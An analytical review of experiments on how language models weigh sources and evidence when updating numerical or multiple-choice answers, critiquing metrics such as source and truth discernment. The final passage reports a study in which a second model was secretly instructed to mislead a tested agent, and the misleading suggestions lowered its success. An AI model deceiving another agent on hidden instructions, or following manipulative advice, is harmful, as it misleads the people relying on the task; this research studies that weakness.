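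People's predictions about their own trust may be unreliable too. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which people's reported trust in a machine differed considerably from how much they relied on it.

### Updates barely followed reliability

Across all models, the size of the update had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that a site's rank in reliability accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in the ranks of the updates, and its rank in popularity for about 0.5%. The researchers write that models rely on popularity roughly twice as much as on reliability, and that both effects are small.

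| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
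| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |

Reliability propensity was 0.51 or 0.52 for every model, so the more reliable of two sites produced the larger update barely more often than chance.

These figures seem to include results from the four prompts meant to help. Their margins of error, about ±0.008 for source discernment, are consistent with about 50,000 trials per model, roughly the total for all five prompts. With the plain prompt alone, a sample of 2,000 trials gave a source discernment of 0.029 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.023 for GPT-5-mini, slightly below the main figures.

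The preference for popular sites may not be a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learned in training to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness, which is reasonable if popular sites are more accurate on average. The shortcut fails in this experiment because the researchers chose sites for which popularity and reliability are roughly unrelated, and the model had no way to know this. The reliability scores are also probably noisier than the popularity scores, which would lower the correlation with reliability more than the correlation with popularity. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) addresses the problem of background knowledge by inventing sources and stating their circulation.

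The names of news outlets could also affect models even if the correlation is near zero. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose between news articles about 3,855 events, and found that the outlet's name strongly influenced the choice. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. A model with such strong preferences could still score near zero in Learn2Discern if its preferences don't match the reliability scores, or if they matter less for numbers than for news.

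### Truth discernment varied much more

Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5, and truth propensity from 0.40 to 0.55 for the same two models. These differences are far larger than the margins of error, although the researchers describe the models as near chance on truth discernment.

Each trial had one of five outcomes. The model started with a correct prior and kept it in 28.3% of all trials, and gave it up in 8.2%. In the remaining trials the prior was wrong. The model moved towards the truth in 21.3% of all trials, stayed where it was in 20.1%, and moved away from the truth in 22.1%. So when models with a wrong prior moved, they were slightly more likely to move away from the truth than towards it.

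That balance depends heavily on the mix of claims. Four in five claims were wrong by a factor of two or three, which is surely a far higher share than in ordinary news. A model that accepted every claim would do badly here but might do quite well on the web. The 28.3% also includes trials in which the claim was true and agreed with the model. When the claim was wrong, models kept a right answer 72% of the time. The researchers list 50% as the chance level for this score, but it has no natural chance level, because a model that never updates would score 100% and one that always changes its answer at least slightly would score zero.

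Updates were better on topics where the model already did well. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, the accuracy of the priors correlated at 0.58 with the ratio of good to bad updates. Models were also much more accurate about members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than about other countries. The researchers conclude that web search may do less than hoped to fill the gaps in a model's knowledge. But a stronger model doesn't necessarily gain more from a given claim. In over ten million trials with twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence could help weaker models and harm stronger ones. A model with more right answers also has more answers that could change from right to wrong.

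### What size and recency improved

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same family. In the three OpenAI pairs, the larger model scored 0.03 to 0.09 higher on truth discernment and kept correct answers more often, by 8 to 21 percentage points. In the Qwen pair, the larger model scored 0.17 lower on truth discernment.

The newer model did better in all four comparisons with an older one. Its truth discernment was 0.12 to 0.16 higher, and its correct defence 5 to 29 points higher. This fits the researchers' suggestion that better reasoning helps a model judge how plausible a claim is.

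Source discernment showed no such trend. It rose by 0.03 from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, fell by 0.025 from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and hardly changed in the other two comparisons of newer and older models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored about 0.02 to 0.03 higher than their smaller versions, so the researchers' summary that size doesn't help is slightly too strong. But gains this small would make almost no practical difference. One explanation the researchers offer is that judging sources requires knowledge about particular sites, which training may not reliably provide.

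### Is it only hearsay?

In the basic prompt, a user tells the model what a site said. The user might be mistaken or lying, particularly if they say Reuters reported twice the actual number of countries in Africa. A sensible reader would discount the user's account in such cases, so the site's reliability would matter less.

The researchers tested this by repeating 2,000 trials per model on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini with two other prompts. One told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. The other presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment for GPT-4.1-mini was 0.029 with the original prompt, 0.037 with the verified claim and 0.034 with the search result. The figures for GPT-5-mini, in the same order, were 0.023, 0.014 and 0.002. None of the differences was statistically significant.

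This makes it unlikely that the hearsay wording hides a strong sensitivity to reliability, but the samples were too small to detect a weak one, with a margin of error of about ±0.044 on each figure. The check also covers only two small models, and hearsay does affect updates in some newer models. Jhang presented the same new fact either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the "someone said" version moved the model's probabilities 2 to 9 percentage points less. That experiment didn't vary the reliability of a named source, so it can't show whether the smaller updates hide differences in how models treat different sites.

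### Misjudging a site and ignoring one's own judgement

A model's updates could fail to track the reliability of sites because the model misjudges the sites, or because it judges them well but doesn't use those judgements when it updates. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to update more for reliable sites.

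The models' ratings of the 132 sites correlated at 0.41 with the experts' scores, so the models had some idea of which sites were reliable. The updates correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but only 0.09 with the experts' scores. The researchers conclude that the low correlation with the experts' scores arises partly because models judge sites only moderately well, and partly because they don't fully use their own ratings even when told to.

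Models may misjudge some sites because they know little about them. A third of the sites are in the lowest tier of popularity and may have rarely appeared in training data. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked eight models to rate news outlets and found that larger models more often refused to give a rating because they lacked information. The Learn2Discern prompt requires a number, so a guess looks the same as an informed rating.

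The correlation of 0.46 is harder to interpret, because the models had already seen the claim when they rated the site. If a site claims that Africa has 162 countries, a model may lower its rating of the site because of that claim and keep its own answer. The rating and the update would then both depend on the claim, and their correlation would overstate how much the model's view of the site influenced its update. Asking for the ratings in separate conversations, without any claims, would remove this problem. The correlation is also weak evidence of what models do when nobody asks them to consider reliability.

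### Worse claims are also further away

The truth discernment score has a serious flaw. It uses the absolute size of the update, which can be larger for wilder claims because they are further from the model's first answer. Suppose a model correctly answers that Africa has 54 countries, then always moves 30% of the way to whatever a site claims. It would update more on wilder claims, even though it moves the same fraction of the way each time. People in similar experiments also move about 30% of the way on average, according to Love and colleagues.

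| Claim | Improvement, prior 54 | Update, prior 54 | Improvement, prior 180 | Update, prior 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −36 | 10.8 | 90 | 48.6 |
| 27 | −27 | 8.1 | 99 | 45.9 |
| 54 | 0 | 0 | 126 | 37.8 |
| 108 | −54 | 16.2 | 72 | 21.6 |
| 162 | −108 | 32.4 | 18 | 5.4 |

With the correct prior of 54, the least accurate claim produces the largest update and the true claim produces none. Ranking the claims by accuracy gives the exact reverse of ranking them by update size, so truth discernment is −1, the lowest possible score. One would expect a score of 0, meaning no discernment, because the model gives every claim the same weight. If the same model starts with a prior of 180 and treats claims the same way, its score is +0.6.

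A model can score badly even if it gives much more weight to accurate claims. Suppose its initial estimate is 50, and it moves all the way to a true claim of 54 but only 10% of the way to a false claim of 162. It has given the true claim ten times as much weight, but its estimate moved by 4 for the true claim and 11.2 for the false one, so this pair of trials counts against it.

A model can therefore score near zero and still discern fairly well. A model with a right prior can avoid the problem only by ignoring wrong claims completely, so truth discernment partly measures the same thing as correct defence. GPT-5 scored highest on both measures and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest. Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, since it has good truth discernment but is poor at keeping right answers. Truth propensity has the same flaw because it also compares absolute updates.

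An older experiment suggests that models do discount implausible claims. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models documents with altered answers, including many numbers multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10. They recorded whether the model adopted the document's answer, so an answer further from the model's own didn't automatically count as a larger update. The further an answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. In one example, GPT-4o put a drug's maximum daily dose at 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It adopted 45 mg from an altered document but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. GPT-4o still relied on the documents far too much overall, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one from the document in 61% of cases. Claude Opus did so in 31%.

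A better score would use the share of the distance that the model moves, which psychologists call the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (posterior − prior) / (claim − prior)

This weight is 0.3 in every trial for a model that always moves 30% of the way, whatever the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues use such a weight to simulate how much truth discernment would reduce a model's errors, and find that errors shrink as the weight follows improvement more closely. But they score the actual models using the absolute update, so the simulated curve doesn't show how much a model with a given score gains from outside information.

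The weight of advice can be very large when the claim is close to the prior. With a prior of 50 and a claim of 51, a model that answers 53 has a weight of 3. When the claim equals the prior, the weight is undefined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore leaves out cases in which advice and prior differ by less than five units, and cuts off weights below 0 and above 1. Average weights can also mislead, because a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully otherwise has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising.

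### Mixed scales and unchanged answers

The correlations also pool questions whose answers are on very different scales. A model may change its answer by thousands when asked for a large national statistic, but by at most a few units when asked how many legs an animal has. The ranking of updates therefore reflects which question the model was answering as well as how much it trusted the site.

This adds noise to source discernment and pushes the correlation towards zero. Suppose the sites' reliability scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the distances between prior and claim range from 1 to 10,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A model that always moved a share of the distance equal to the site's reliability would follow the scores perfectly, but its source discernment would be only about 0.28.

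For truth discernment, mixed scales can create a false pattern, because improvement, like the update, is measured in the question's units. A wrong claim about a statistic in the millions has a very large negative improvement, and even a 1% move towards it is a large update. When these questions are pooled with questions about small numbers, the model appears to update most on the worst claims.

Ashkinaze and colleagues limit the influence of outliers by replacing the largest 5% of updates with the value at the 95th percentile and the smallest 5% with the value at the 5th, but this doesn't put the questions on a common scale. Reliability propensity largely solves this problem because it compares sites only on the same question and claim. Its values of 0.51 and 0.52 are the best evidence that sensitivity to reliability is low.

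Models didn't update their answers in 48% of trials, and these tied values limit how high the correlation can be. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* that if a share p of the values are zero, Spearman's correlation can be at most 1 − p³. For p = 0.48, this limit is 0.89, so ties alone can't explain a correlation of 0.03.

However, a model would reach 0.89 only if it ignored the least reliable sites and no others. Models also keep an answer when their confidence in it is high, and the third axiom, on correct defence, requires them to keep a correct answer no matter how reliable the site is. If the 48% of unchanged answers were unrelated to the site, even a model that ranked its other updates perfectly by reliability would score only about 0.28. Adding the mixed scales from the earlier example would lower the score to about 0.08. A model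 that satisfies the axiom on correct defence therefore loses points on source discernment.

Ties also affect reliability propensity, because each counts as half a win. If 60% of pairs were tied, a score of 0.52 would mean that the more reliable site won 55% of the remaining pairs, which is still a weak preference.

The correlation of 0.46 between updates and the models' own ratings shows that the measure can detect a strong relationship. The models probably left their answers unchanged when their ratings were low, which would make ties much less of a problem. They very likely paid little attention to the reliability scores, though more than the figure of 0.03 suggests, because that figure could not have reached 1.

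### How much a news rating should count

It is also unclear how much the reliability scores should matter for these questions, because news ratings mostly assess journalism. A site with a low rating for its political coverage may still give the right number of countries in Africa. NewsGuard, one of the six rating services that Lin and colleagues compared, uses nine criteria, which according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. The published combined scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings for legal reasons, but the results with them are very similar.

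Lin and colleagues acknowledge that quality varies within a site and that low-rated sites often reprint news agency reports. Media Bias/Fact Check is another of the six services. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that process images judge news brands, describes its ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

If ratings are a poor guide to the accuracy of such figures, even an ideal reader should treat highly and poorly rated sites almost alike. In the car-ownership example of the previous section, the reader had a prior of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and the site either measured the share properly or gave an arbitrary number. Suppose highly rated sites measure it properly 95% of the time and poorly rated ones 85%. A claim of 50 should move the reader's estimate to 44.9 if it comes from a highly rated site and to 44.6 if it comes from a poorly rated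 one. With a claim of 80, the difference disappears.

Ashkinaze and colleagues reply to part of this objection. They agree that reliability depends on the subject, but point out that nobody has ratings by subject that cover many sites and subjects. They chose news sites because these cover many topics, and they argue that combining several rating services makes the score less dependent on any one of them. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of general quality, but it doesn't show that general quality makes much difference to the accuracy of a trivia answer or a World Bank statistic. Political or medical claims, where the sites' error rates probably differ much more, would be a fairer test of whether models can use a site's reputation.

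### The age of the models

The newest model in the experiment, GPT-5, came out in 2025. Newer models showed better truth discernment than older ones in every comparison, so later models may well do better still. The source discernment results give much less reason to expect an improvement.

Newer models do respond to some differences in the quality of evidence. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) gave several models, including GPT-6, an accounting case in which a company's managers defended a figure that differed from the one the auditors expected. The paper measured each answer as a percentage of the gap between the two figures, which avoids mixed scales. When the managers offered only an explanation, GPT-6 stayed at the auditors' figure in every setting. With three supporting documents, most models moved 20 to 70 percentage points of the gap towards the managers' figure.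 The models could read and check these documents, whereas in Learn2Discern they had only the name of a site.

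## Experiments in which the correct update can be calculated

When a prompt gives a source's accuracy as a number, experimenters can calculate how far the source's answer should move a model's belief, which they can't do for real news sites. The results so far differ greatly between models. Two small models tested in October 2026 moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. Two of four larger models followed wrong answers far more often from a source described as 90% reliable than from one described as 20% reliable, while the other two followed them almost equally often from both.

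### Bayes' rule without a source

A model that mishandles evidence in general will probably mishandle sources too. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested how models update on evidence, using models trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants. In one example, a speaker mentions a preference for social observers before naming a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each name before and after this remark, and to the remark given each name. By Bayes' rule, the remark should shift the log-odds of Austen against Shakespeare by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability given Austen to its probability given Shakespeare.

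The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the calculated shifts and the actual ones, measured over 6,460 comparisons. It was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. But the shifts were too small. In the models that Imran and colleagues list, the average shift was only 0.3 to 0.5 for a calculated shift of 1, and between 24% and 36% of shifts went in the wrong direction. The coefficient does not penalise shifts for being too small, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1.

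Coherence can also fall as evidence accumulates. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games against an opponent who was one of two types. If one type plays action A 70% of the time and the other 30%, every A should multiply the odds of the first type by about 2.3, whether it comes in the first round or the fifteenth. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated those beliefs with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the opponent's type from a model's internal activity.

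At first, the beliefs read by the probe were much more coherent than the stated ones. By round 10, their coefficient had fallen below half its starting value, and in a poker game and a word game this took only three turns. The updates had become too small. Part of the decline in the longer game may come from the measurement, since the calculated odds are often extreme after ten rounds and a simple probe may not represent extreme odds well. This explanation is less convincing for a decline within three turns.

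In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave models evidence that varied in informativeness and reliability. Models became more confident in an answer when they received true evidence for it, as Bayesian theory requires, but they broke other Bayesian requirements with other kinds of evidence. Strong evidence could also make models highly confident without making their answers correct.

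### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues, whose formula gives the correct shift in belief for a source with a known error rate, tested three small reasoning models: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they chose 800 four-option questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and picked one option per question regardless of whether it was right. They then added a sentence saying that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought this option was the answer. The model reasoned and answered up to 500 times per prompt, and they measured its belief in the option as the share of answers that named it.

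The dog's opinion raised the option's log-odds by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. The friend's opinion had nearly the same effect, and the professor's raised the log-odds by 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. By the formula, Qwen's shifts would be correct if the dog were right 79% of the time and the professor 94% of the time. For Gemma, the figures are 73% and 91%. In one reasoning trace, Qwen wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

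These updates had close to the form that Bayes' rule requires. A given source should add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prior, and the average shift hardly depended on the prior for options that a model had originally chosen between 10% and 90% of the time. The other three options also roughly kept their proportions to one another. Adjusting only the named option's log-odds accounted for 95% to 99% of the change in the answers, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

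The shifts varied from question to question, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma for the dog. A professor may know more about some subjects than others, which could justify different shifts, but there is no reason to think a dog does. Most of the variation had little to do with the source, because the questions on which a model shifted most for the dog were largely those on which it shifted most for the friend (correlations of 0.78 to 0.89). So it would be a mistake to read a large shift on a single question as a sign of trust in the source.

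Guo and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for following hints during training could produce this pattern. They tested the idea on a tiny network that first learned to respond to two sources, one informative and one worthless. They then gave it the same reward for choosing either source's answer. Afterwards the worthless source moved its answers substantially, though still less than the informative one. Such training can therefore cause the pattern, but the researchers couldn't check whether it did so in the three language models because they lacked the necessary training details and intermediate versions.

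### Nine stated accuracies

In the dog experiment, a model might reasonably take the sentence as a hint from the user about the right answer. Guo and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity in a second experiment. The prompt described an independent predictor that was right with a stated probability and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random, and then gave the predictor's answer. They tested nine accuracies on 200 questions each for Qwen and Gemma.

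| Stated accuracy | Calculated shift in log-odds | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | +2.83 | +1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

Raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds of the option it named, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the named option even when the stated accuracy was no better than chance, or worse. A predictor with a stated accuracy of 0% is always wrong, yet Qwen chose the option it named 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, both up from 49% without the predictor.

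Qwen's shift at 95% is almost exactly right. An experimenter who tested only a highly reliable source would have concluded that the model updates well, so this kind of test needs unreliable sources too.

The models could move away from an option when the prompt stated that a professor thought it was *not* the answer. The option's log-odds then fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models seem not to have inferred that an answer from a usually wrong source is probably wrong. Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model reduced the average shift considerably, but it was still positive, at 0.44 in both models. A warning not to rely on an untrusted web excerpt reduced the shifts by 1 to 2 units and left them well above zero.

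These models have perhaps a hundredth of the parameters of the largest open ones. Guo and colleagues chose small models because the experiment requires hundreds of reasoned answers to every question, and they leave open whether large models behave the same way.

### Larger models and wrong answers

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, a thousand each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each model first answered a question without a hint. In another prompt, the researchers told it that a source with 20%, 50% or 90% accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly switched to that option.

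| Model | Source called 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma-4-31B responded strongly to the stated figure, although the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B had barely responded to it. This suggests that the small models fail partly because of their size. But Qwen3-32B, which is also far larger than the models Guo and colleagues tested, followed the worst source as readily as the best.

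A low number in the table's last column isn't necessarily good, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is one of the better models. Suppose a model's doubts are spread evenly over the other options and the source's mistakes are random. The option the source names should then become more likely than the model's own answer exactly when the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. A source that is right 20% of the time should almost never change an answer, so Qwen3-32B's 27% is clearly a fault. But a source that is right 90% of the time should change any answer held with less than 90% confidence. Without hints, the models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly, so they should have been unsure of many of their right answers. Gemma's 59% in the last column may well be closer to the correct rate than GPT-5.4's 10%.

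Nobody recorded the models' confidence, so the correct rates can't be calculated, and Ravikiran and Vohra say that their results do not establish that the models defer too much. They also did not report how often a model switches to the same wrong option when an irrelevant sentence is added, so rates of one or two percent could be noise.

### The stated percentage is itself only a claim

Ravikiran and Vohra point out that a stated reliability is just more text in the prompt. In their experiment, the source described as "90% reliable" was wrong every time. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the predictor named the same option whatever its stated accuracy, and that option was right on 44% of Qwen's questions and 40.5% of Gemma's. The calculated shifts are correct for a reader who believes the description of the source, but a reader may have reason to doubt it.

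Doubt about the stated accuracies brings the correct updates closer together. Suppose a reader gives the stated accuracy a 50% chance of being true and otherwise expects the source to be right 70% of the time. A source called 5% accurate then has an expected accuracy of 37.5%, so its answer should raise the log-odds of the option it names by 0.59. If the reader fully trusted the stated accuracy, the same answer should lower them. A source called 95% accurate has an expected accuracy of 82.5%, so its answer should raise the log-odds by 2.65. The two updates differ by 2.06, compared with 5.89 under full trust.

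Doubt of this kind doesn't seem to justify the small models' shifts. Qwen's shifts at stated accuracies of 5% and 95% match those of a reader who thinks the stated accuracy has only a 16% chance of being true, and who expects an unnamed predictor to be right 95% of the time if it is false. For Gemma, the figures are 10% and 66%. The predictor's accuracy and its answer come from the same few lines of text, so it would be strange to reject the first while accepting the second almost without question.

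For the same reason, it is harder to credit models that do follow the number, since anyone can write "correct 99% of the time" next to a false claim. These experiments show whether a model can use information about reliability that it has already accepted, but not whether it can tell which sources are reliable or which descriptions of sources to believe.

### A reporter whose reliability the model must estimate

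*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's estimate of a source's reliability from the calculation that uses it. A red urn holds mostly red chips and a blue urn mostly blue ones. The model is given the mix and the prior probability of each urn, sees one chip, and works out which urn the chip probably came from. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this. It must state how reliable it thinks the reporter is, then give its final belief about the urn.

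Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, 70% of those in the blue urn are blue, and both urns are equally likely at the start. Seeing a red chip raises the probability of the red urn to 70%. A reporter who is right 80% of the time then says that a second chip is red. If the urn is red, the probability of this report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, counting both true reports of red chips and false reports of blue ones. If the urn is blue, the probability is 0.38. The report therefore multiplies the odds of the red urn by 1.63 and raises its probability from 70% to 79%. A model that treated the reports as 50% reliable would stay at 70%, and one that treated them as always correct would go to 84%.

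Nine of ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models calculated the update almost perfectly. Their final beliefs were typically within 0.001 log-odds of those implied by their own estimates of reliability. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 often made substantial errors. The prompt instructed the models to use Bayes' rule, so this result shows that they can apply it, but is weaker evidence about whether they do so unasked.

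Nearly all the errors came from the reliability estimates. In about 98% of sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra either estimated the reporter's reliability at exactly 50%, which makes the report uninformative, or trusted the reporter completely. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose exactly 50% in 73% of sessions. Claude Opus 5 never chose 50% and usually chose around 90%. Almost no estimates in any configuration fell between 50% and 60%, so the models seem to have first decided whether to judge the reporter at all.

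Many models explained their estimate of 50% by saying that the source had no track record, which is reasonable. Complete trust is harder to defend, particularly since every report came with a remark that the reporter wasn't sure how much it revealed. It is also hard to defend changing an estimate because of irrelevant facts, but describing the reporter as tall or left-handed made some models more likely to answer 50%.

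Race had a larger effect in some configurations. GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, disregarded 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% from people described as white, often stating that it did not use race in its assessment. When it did assess reporters, it rated those described as Black slightly more reliable (85% against 81%). If disregarded reports are counted as 50%, its average reliability estimate was 69% for reporters described as Black and 78% for those described as white. In contrast, Terra disregarded reporters described as white slightly more often, and Opus 5 disregarded no reports.

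Showing the models a reporter's track record largely removed these differences. Arnold and colleagues extended the game to twelve rounds, scored the reliability estimates and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. At low reasoning effort, Luna's average estimate rose from 51% to 76%. It followed the standard formula for estimating reliability from a track record, which gives about 75% after eleven reports if 80% were true. By the last rounds, estimates for reporters described as Black and those described as white differed by less than two percentage points in four of the five configurations tested. These models can therefore learn a source's reliability from verified outcomes, at least when the outcomes are few, clearly set out and about a single source.

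### How much evidence stands behind a stated rate

A few new mistakes should lower trust in a source much more after 10 reports than after 100, even if the percentage of correct reports was the same before the mistakes. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models account for this difference, using a coin with an unknown bias.

They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a written-out record of tosses or a summary such as 48 heads in 64 tosses, and asked for an estimate. They then added sixteen new tosses and asked again. The weight of the old belief, measured in tosses, is

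weight = 16 × (effect of the old proportion of heads) / (effect of the new proportion)

If the old proportion influences the final estimate four times as much as the new one, the old belief has the weight of 64 tosses, which is correct for a reader who has seen 64 tosses.

The models usually got this wrong. When they answered without written reasoning, they treated 64 tosses as if they were between 20 and 53 tosses when the tosses were written out, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarised. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. A model can therefore give the right estimate at first and still respond far too much or too little to later evidence, and an experiment that records only one update would not detect this.

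Li and colleagues also had a source state the coin's bias, and gave the source a record of 55% or 95% accuracy on earlier forecasts. A Bayesian reader would discount the less accurate source from the start and abandon its figure once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both. Llama-3.1-8B responded differently to two questions that have the same correct answer. After sixteen tosses, it did not revise the stated figure at all when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, but it did when asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads.

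The problem largely disappeared when three of the models reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, giving 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 whether they saw a summary or the full record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full record. The improvement may depend on having numbers to add up, which most claims about the world don't provide.

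### Speakers with something to gain

A source's reliability can also depend on its motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a mathematical account of how a rational listener should treat a recommendation. In this account, a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing two rewards:

joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

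A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 only about personal gain. The listener works backwards from the recommendation to the product's quality. A friend who earns nothing from the recommendation would mostly recommend good products, so it is strong evidence of quality. A stranger on a $1,000 commission would probably recommend even a bad product, so the recommendation is weak evidence.

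The researchers first tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to pass on. Two copies of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture. The second copy then saw either the first copy's advice or its secretly observed answer, and could revise its own estimate. Both models moved further towards observed answers than towards advice, and further when the rewards were cooperative than when they were competitive. People showed the same pattern but moved only 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards observed answers, whereas models that reasoned step by step moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases.

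In the main experiment, sixteen speakers made recommendations about finance, property and medicine, with one speaker for each combination of four degrees of closeness to the listener and four payments. In separate conversations, each model rated how much it trusted the speakers, how attractive the payments were, and how good the recommended option was. Wu and colleagues used the rational account to predict the ratings of the option from the ratings of trust and payment, then correlated these predictions with the models' actual ratings.

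The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning models scored lower, at about 0.71 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was the listener but −0.14 when it advised a user who had received the recommendation. Three models with three to eight billion parameters scored between 0.29 and 0.61.

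These high correlations were much lower with real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. The correlation was between −0.01 and 0.19, depending on the model and prompt. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to between 0.03 and 0.31. The rational account also tended to fit short transcripts better than long ones, which supports the researchers' view that other details distract the models from the speaker's motives.

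Differences between the two setups may explain part of the fall, which would make it less worrying. In the main experiment, a model rated all sixteen speakers in one conversation, which made the differences in closeness and payment obvious. It judged each advertisement separately, and all of the channels had been paid. If the advertisements differ little in trust and incentives, most of the variation in the quality ratings will come from other information in the transcript, which the model may be right to use. The benchmark also relies on each model's own trust ratings, so a model that consistently trusts the wrong people can still score well.

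More recent models are still vulnerable to advisers with hidden motives, although the evidence comes from an experiment without a calculated correct update. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks such as choosing the best offer among online listings that included a scam. A second model, secretly instructed to help or to mislead, made suggestions at every step. Helpful advice raised the success rate by an average of 20 percentage points and misleading advice lowered it by 41, even though the models, when asked, rated the misleading suggestions as harmful on average. With only 4 to 10 tasks of each type, the figures for individual models are rough, but the average effect is too large to be due to chance.

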